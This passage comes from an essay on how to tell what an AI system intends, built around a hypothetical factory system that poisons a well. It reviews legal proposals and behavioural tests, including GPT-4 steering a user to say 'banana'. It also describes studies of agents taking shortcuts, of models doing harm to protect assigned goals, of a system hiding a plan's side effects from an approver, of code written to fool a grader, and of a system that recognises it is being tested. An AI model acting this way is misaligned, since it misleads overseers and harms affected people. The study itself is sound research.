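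Ayres and Balkin propose that where the law requires intention, it should presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. They would also hold the people who design, maintain and deploy the programs to objective standards such as reasonable care, which do not depend on anyone's actual state of mind. They argue that the usual reason for considering a defendant's state of mind is to protect human freedom. For example, people might keep quiet about public figures if they could lose a lawsuit over an honest error. A program has no such freedom to protect, and the threat of a lawsuit does not deter it from speaking.

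The presumption resembles Sidgwick's definition of intention but is wider, because it also covers foreseeable effects that the system did not foresee. Ayres and Balkin offer it only as a legal device, since they deny that current programs have intentions in the way that humans do. That denial may not matter, because the fix-the-outcome test can identify what a system intends from its causal model and utilities, whether or not it has anything like a human mind.

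The presumption also treats all foreseeable harms alike. It would count a factory system as intending to poison the well whether it did so to drive the villagers away or only as a side effect. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, propose that courts weigh a list of factors to decide when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without treating the system as a legal person. An approach like this could distinguish between these two cases.

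Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, the factory's owner could be liable for poisoning the well even if the system had never predicted it. Better prediction still matters because it affects what a reasonable company could have foreseen. Once the system has recorded a forecast that the waste will reach the well, the company can hardly say that nobody could have known. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that responsibility would fall in the wrong place if developers could excuse themselves by saying that exactly how the harm came about was too new or too complicated to anticipate. A company may know that factory waste can poison wells without knowing which crack in the clay will carry its waste.

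Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, traces responsibility through the human decisions behind an AI system. People choose what the system will optimise, select its training data, decide where to deploy it and with what safeguards, and give it instructions. Someone then has a duty to monitor and correct it. Hilbert argues that each of these people is responsible in proportion to how specific their intention was and how foreseeable the harm was. He compares a developer to the maker of a fair die, who chooses the possible results and how likely each one is, but not the result of a given roll.

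Hilbert's account explains responsibility better than it explains intention. The designer who left the well out of the scoring formula intended the formula to reward production. That doesn't show that the designer intended the well to be poisoned, any more than the system did. Hilbert cites Anscombe's remark that people cannot pretend not to intend the means they choose, but the poisoning was not the designer's means to anything. The designer is responsible for the poisoning because a careful designer would have expected a formula with no term for the neighbours to produce plans that harm them. Hilbert's account rests mostly on foreseeability, and someone who thinks we intend only what we act to bring about can accept it.

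Hilbert thinks that the chain of human decisions would break only if a system could replace its own objectives with ones that did not derive from any human choice, and that no existing system can do this. If he is right, a system's developers cannot fully defend themselves by saying "the system decided". They chose the scoring formula, or the training used in its place, and could have penalised poisoned wells more heavily or ruled out plans that cause them.

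Whether the developers can plead ignorance depends on how they used the system's forecasts. Under what Shah and colleagues call *informed oversight*, a person who has to approve a plan can ask the system to describe the plan's main side effects. A developer who never asks has little excuse if the system could have answered. If the developer asks and the system hides the poisoning, the developer has a much better excuse for approving the plan, but may still have to explain why it put a system that would hide it in charge of a factory.

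## How one could tell what an AI system intends

Asking the factory system to list its plan's side effects may reveal that it expects to poison the well. On Sidgwick's definition, that would be enough to show that the system intends to poison it. But if an agent intends only what it acts to bring about, we also need evidence about the system's reasons. If engineers wrote its scoring formula, they can apply the fix-the-outcome test to the formula on paper. The most capable AI systems learned their behaviour in training and contain no such formula, so the evidence has to come from what they do, what they write and what happens inside them.

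### Guaranteeing an effect and watching for a change

Ward and colleagues turn the fix-the-outcome test into an experiment. We first observe the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. We then change the world so that some effect will happen whatever the agent does, and let the agent choose again. If it switches to another policy, it *behaviourally* intended the effect. The smallest-set rule from their definition based on the agent's beliefs and utilities still applies, but we can run the experiment without knowing those beliefs or utilities.

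Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree whenever the agent meets two conditions. It must be robustly optimal, meaning that it picks a policy with the highest expected utility however we alter its world. It must also switch to the alternative policy unless its original policy is strictly better.

Without the condition about ties, the test can give the wrong answer. Suppose running the factory costs nothing and the system gives the well no weight. If we guarantee the goods either way, running and idling both score 10. A system that kept the factory running out of habit would appear not to be acting for the goods, even though they had been its only reason to run it.

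Robust optimality excludes agents that change their behaviour because an unfamiliar situation confuses them. Without this requirement, a thermostat that turns off the heating when the sun warms the room would count as having intended to warm the room. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition covers a broad range of systems, and think it is more appropriate the better we can model a system as a rational agent. The definition should suit an agent with near-perfect foresight, since such an agent could also predict what its plans would cause in the altered worlds.

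### The coin, the ambulance and the banana

The clearest trial uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. In the standard levels, the coin is always at the far right. Other researchers had trained one program on those levels and another on levels where the coin could be in many places. Both reach the coin in a standard level, so one could not tell them apart by watching a recording of ordinary play.

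When Ward and colleagues put the coin directly in front of the first program, it still went to the end of the level. Guaranteeing the coin did not change its behavior, so they conclude that it had not intended to get the coin. The program trained on varied levels stopped heading for the end once the coin was in front of it, so it had intended to get the coin. They add that they could not feasibly check every combination of effects. The experiment shows only that the coin alone was not a sufficient reason for the first program to run to the end.

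Researchers also tried the test on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. A user tells GPT-4 that he may be having a heart attack and asks whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 tells him to call the emergency number and not to treat himself. If the user adds that an ambulance is already on the way, GPT-4 advises chewing the aspirin. Its advice changed once help was certain to arrive, which is evidence that it intended to get the user to seek help.

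In another conversation, Ward and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user mentioned a banana unprompted, it simply agreed that this was a great choice, but when the user mentioned an apple, it kept steering towards bananas. By the test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple". Ward and colleagues then told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It hinted at monkeys until the user said the word, then went back to hinting at bananas, so by the test it also intended the user to say "monkey" as a means to "banana".

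The test seems to give the wrong result in a case where a user asks GPT-4 to translate a French text that contains dangerous instructions. GPT-4 translates it, but refuses when the user makes the same request and adds that he already knows how to do what the text describes. Taken at face value, this means GPT-4 intended to give the user the dangerous knowledge, since it refused to translate the text when he would have that knowledge anyway.

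Ward and colleagues offer two readings. GPT-4 may not have recognised the purpose of the instructions until the user stated it, in which case it did not intend to teach him. Or it may have recognised the purpose all along, and the added sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. On the second reading, they think it may have intended to teach him.

That concession seems unnecessary. In the banana conversation, GPT-4 stopped hinting because there was nothing left to achieve. In the translation, the added sentence gave it a reason to refuse, so its refusal is not evidence that it had been translating in order to spread the knowledge. The sentence both guaranteed the effect and named the danger. A better experiment would include a third version that names the danger without saying that the user already knows about it. If GPT-4 refused that request too, naming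 the danger would explain the refusal.

### Tests on newer models

*Model Incrimination* (2026) applies a similar method to more recent models. It studies AI agents that do something worrying in six simulated environments, to find out whether the cause is a bad motive or something harmless, such as confusion. Investigators first read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, for ideas about why it acted. They then test those ideas by changing the environment. Since nobody knows the true reason, they look for agreement between separate experiments.

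Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, took shortcuts in its tasks. Experiments indicate that it did so because it tends to prefer actions that take less effort. The investigators also looked for signs that the model believed it was going against the user's wishes. They found none, but other possible explanations limited their confidence that the belief was absent. So they had better evidence of why Kimi took the shortcuts than of what it knew. In the factory case, by contrast, the forecast establishes what the system knew but not why it acted.

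Some tests examine cases in which harm is plainly a means. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, a goal that it could keep only by doing something harmful. They first had the model rank goals by importance and harms by severity, comparing two at a time. A weighted sum of the two rankings explained over half of the variation in how strongly the model favoured harm, in combinations of goal and harm that were not used to set the weights. The model leaned more towards harm when the goal was more important, and more towards refusing when the harm was worse.

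The model's choices depended on both the goal and the harm, but the same pattern could appear if the harm were only a side effect. A factory system that subtracts points for a poisoned well is also more likely to go ahead when the goods are worth more and the poisoning is less serious. To show that the harm was a means, we would have to guarantee the goal in advance and see whether the model still caused the harm.

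Jaipersaud and Creager also warn against inferring much from how often a model does harm. In one version, the model had to discover the conflict by reading a simulated mailbox. Its rate of harmful actions was low mostly because it never got as far as either doing the harm or refusing to. A safety test that reported only the low rate could make the model look more scrupulous than it was.

### The intention quotient

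Another approach asks how hard an agent seems to have been trying. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, compare the agent with others that could have been in its place. They use a model that lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, and the probability of what happens next. From this they calculate three probabilities that an event, such as a collision, will occur: the highest that any policy could achieve (*P*max), the lowest (*P*min), and the one that results from the agent's own policy (*P*agent). The intention quotient is

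(*P*agent − *P*min) / (*P*max − *P*min).

For example, suppose the most dangerous driving would hit a pedestrian with a probability of 90 per cent, the safest with 10 per cent, and the driver's actual driving with 70 per cent. The quotient is 60/80, or 0.75. The difference between the highest and lowest probabilities, here 80 percentage points, is the *scope of agency*. If the scope is small, the agent could do little to affect the result, so the quotient is weak evidence.

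Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that hits a pedestrian on a slippery road, where a parked truck blocks the view. They required a quotient of at least 0.75 and a scope of at least 0.5 to conclude that there was evidence of intention. In the original scene the quotient was 0.73, but the scope was only 0.18, because no driver could have done much on that road. So they generated variations, for example by making the road less slippery or removing the truck. Averaged over 21 scenes, the quotient and scope reached the thresholds.

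They then compared three drivers. The driver that hit the pedestrian whenever it could scored 0.86, a reckless one that disregarded the pedestrian scored 0.53, and a cautious one scored 0.14. The method was still inconclusive about the reckless driver after 100 scenes. Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI*, explains how each driver was designed.

The method is less successful when a side effect is certain. The factory system could have left the well clean by idling, so *P*min is 0. Its plan is certain to poison the well, so *P*agent and *P*max are both 1. The quotient and the scope of agency are therefore both 1, the strongest possible evidence of intention. They would be the same whether the system wanted the well poisoned, ignored the well or subtracted three points for poisoning it. The reckless driver scored lower only because ignoring a pedestrian doesn't always lead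 to hitting one.

Varying the scene can help for the same reason as the failure test, but only if some variations let the system produce the goods without poisoning the well. Suppose that in some variations the cheapest place to put the waste is nowhere near the well. A system that is indifferent to the well would use that place and its average quotient would fall, while one that was trying to poison the well would pay more to keep doing so. The quotient also depends on which policies we compare. If we exclude idling and every remaining policy poisons the well, the scope of agency is 0 and the quotient is undefined.

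The thesis concedes that the method can classify a faulty system as intentional. For example, a self-driving car might misread 30 speed-limit signs as 80 and so speed in slow areas. The car is trying to obey the limit, but it behaves the same way as a car designed to speed there. The thesis argues that the method is still useful for accountability, since other road users face a systematic danger either way. This danger is a reason to hold the manufacturer responsible, but not to say that the car intended to speed. Cano Córdoba and colleagues claim to find only incomplete evidence of intention, partly because they do not model what the agent believes.

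### Scoring the system as a whole

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose measuring how much a system behaves like something with intentions. Their Functional Intentionality Test gives it a score from 0 to 4 on each of five features:

- purpose, or keeping to a stable objective
- foresight, or anticipating later consequences
- volition, or starting actions without a prompt
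- temporal commitment, or persisting over time and through interruptions
- coherence, or fitting means to ends consistently

The average places the system in one of five levels, and systems at higher levels should get closer human oversight. Chiappetta and Mahari illustrate the test with an imaginary system that drafts contracts, which scores about 3.0 and so falls in the second-highest level. They describe the test as a proposal that still needs validation.

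An average score that includes foresight would not help a court decide whether the factory system intended to poison the well. The system would get the same score whether it poisoned the well to drive out the villagers or as a side effect. Better prediction would also raise the score without changing the system's aims. If its foresight score rose from 2 to 4, its average would rise by 0.4, which could move it from 2.6 to 3.0 and into a higher level. That may be a good reason to supervise the system more closely, since a system that foresees more can also plan more, but it is not evidence that the system intends more of what it causes.

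### What behaviour leaves open

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove that there are limits to what we can learn about an AI system by watching it, because different internal models of the world can fit everything we see it do. This holds even if we assume that the system chooses whatever its model predicts will be best, and that it is right about the effects of its decisions in the setting where we observe it.

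In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. The AI could have either of two internal models, which match exactly on what happened to past patients. But if patients also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure, the first treatment is better under one model and the second is better under the other. The original records don't show which model the AI has.

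Bellot and colleagues apply this to fairness. In the sense they use, an AI intends to be fair if, according to its own model, a person's expected outcome would be the same if that person had belonged to another group. They prove that any observed behaviour is compatible both with the AI meeting this standard and with it falling far short. We can infer somewhat more from behaviour about how much harm an AI believes it is causing, but we can still only narrow the amount to a range.

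These results concern an AI that we watch without interfering. Bellot and colleagues also show that observing the AI in several altered settings can narrow the range of possible choices. That is a good reason to prefer experiments like Ward and colleagues' to a longer record of ordinary operation. For example, we could learn much more from offering the factory a free filter once than from watching it poison the well for ten more years.

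### Written reasoning and internal activity

A system's intentions would be easier to identify if we could read its reasons directly. *Model Incrimination* treats the chain of thought as a rich source of hypotheses about what drives a model, but not always a faithful account of it. A factory system might write that it chose its plan to produce the goods, and that might be true, but we would still want to know whether it would accept the filter.

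Engineers can also examine the numbers that a model computes internally. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested whether three tools that translate or sort these numbers help to explain a model's behaviour. They collected cases in which a model did something unexpected, such as making an odd coding mistake, and measured how often it did the same thing after they edited the prompt. They then asked another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour, sometimes from the transcript alone and sometimes with one of the tools as well.

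None of the tools improved its predictions. The tools usually described both the behaviour and the feature of the prompt that might have caused it, but almost never said that the feature caused the behaviour. Most of the behaviours were simple, and Karvonen and colleagues allow that the tools may work better on more sophisticated ones, such as writing code to fool a grader. They still consider causal claims based on the tools only suggestive and recommend testing them experimentally where possible. They also note that a model may represent its deception after the fact without having intended to deceive.

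In the factory example, too, finding the poisoned well represented inside the system before it chose would be good evidence that the system foresaw the poisoning. But a system that merely expected the well to be poisoned would represent it just as one that wanted it poisoned would. Evidence from internal activity might therefore refute the claim that the system didn't know about the poisoning more easily than the claim that it wasn't aiming at it.

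Karvonen and colleagues had more success training two models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour. The models' predictions improved even on kinds of cases not included in the training. If this approach extends to more serious behaviour, engineers might be able to ask a system whether it would still run its plan if the well stayed clean, and have some reason to trust the answer.

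### Whether language models intend anything at all

Some philosophers and engineers think AI systems have no intentions to find. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models cannot be morally responsible because they lack two things that responsibility requires. The first is intrinsic *intentionality*, a technical term meaning that a state is about something for the system itself. A thermometer's reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and a thermometer that reads wrongly has malfunctioned, not made a mistake. The second is the capacity to treat actions as one's own and to answer for them.

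Keshet holds that a language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text and then picks one, often partly at random. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers. Randomness does not make anyone the author of an action, though the variation may look like choosing. Writing out intermediate steps does not make the model an author either, in Keshet's view, because it produces those steps the same way. A model may write that people ought to keep their promises and later justify breaking one, without treating either statement as binding on it.

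One objection draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we can understand a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. If this predicts its behaviour well, perhaps nothing more is needed. Keshet replies that even if this approach is useful for prediction, it does not show that anything is meaningful to the system.

Ward and colleagues can avoid much of this dispute because their definition of intention can be tested by behaviour. They chose such a definition partly so that researchers can talk precisely about a system's intentions without making claims about its mind. GPT-4 stopped steering the conversation once the user had said "banana", but kept steering when he said "apple". Its behaviour therefore depended on what steering would achieve, whether or not bananas mean anything to GPT-4. Random sampling doesn't remove this dependence, since we can measure how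 often the model steers under each condition.

Keshet could accept these results and deny only that they show intention in the sense that responsibility requires. That seems reasonable. A behavioural test can distinguish a harm that a system's plan depends on from one that it doesn't, but it can't establish that the system should feel guilty about either. Keshet concludes that responsibility stays with the designers, users and institutions. They have good reason to want the distinction, because a system whose plan depends on a harm will work around a safeguard against it. Ward and colleagues concede that it is unclear how far language models use a causal model in a robustly optimal way.

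### Testing the factory system

Suppose engineers can offer the factory system a filter that keeps the well clean and leaves production unchanged. The table shows how four versions of the system would respond. One version poisons the well to make the villagers leave so that the factory can take their land, which the system values at 4 points. Of the other three, one gains 1 point from the poisoning itself, one gives it no weight, and one loses 3 points because of it.

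| Offer | Means to the land | Welcome | Ignored | Unwelcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free filter | Refuses | Refuses | Either | Accepts |
| Filter with a bonus of 0.5 points | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts |
| Filter that costs 0.5 points | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |
| Free filter, when the factory already owns the land | Either | Refuses | Either | Accepts |

A system that is indifferent to the well will accept the filter for any bonus and refuse it if it costs anything. A system that refuses even with a bonus either has some use for the poisoning or likes it for its own sake. Engineers could tell which by giving the factory the land in advance, because a system that wanted only the land would then have no reason to refuse. If a system dislikes the poisoning, engineers could raise the price of the filter until it refuses, to measure how much it values the village's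 water.

Refusing the filter doesn't quite prove that a system ran its original plan in order to poison the well. The system that welcomes the poisoning might have run the plan for the goods alone when there was no filter. To check, engineers could line the ground so that no waste can reach the well. If the system still runs the plan, it did not need the poisoning. They could also fill the warehouse with goods in advance. If the system then kept the factory running just to poison the well, the poisoning would be a sufficient reason for it to act, and by Ward and colleagues' test it would have intended the poisoning all along. Whether it kept going would depend on the running cost, as in the calculations with the fix-the-outcome test.

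Near-perfect foresight makes the system harder to test in one respect. If engineers merely tell it that a filter is available, it may predict that no filter will arrive, and its answer will then show only how it responds to being tested. The engineers would have to make real offers or feed altered forecasts to the component that scores the plans. They could alter the forecasts in a system that has separate components for forecasting and scoring, but they may not find such components in a language model.
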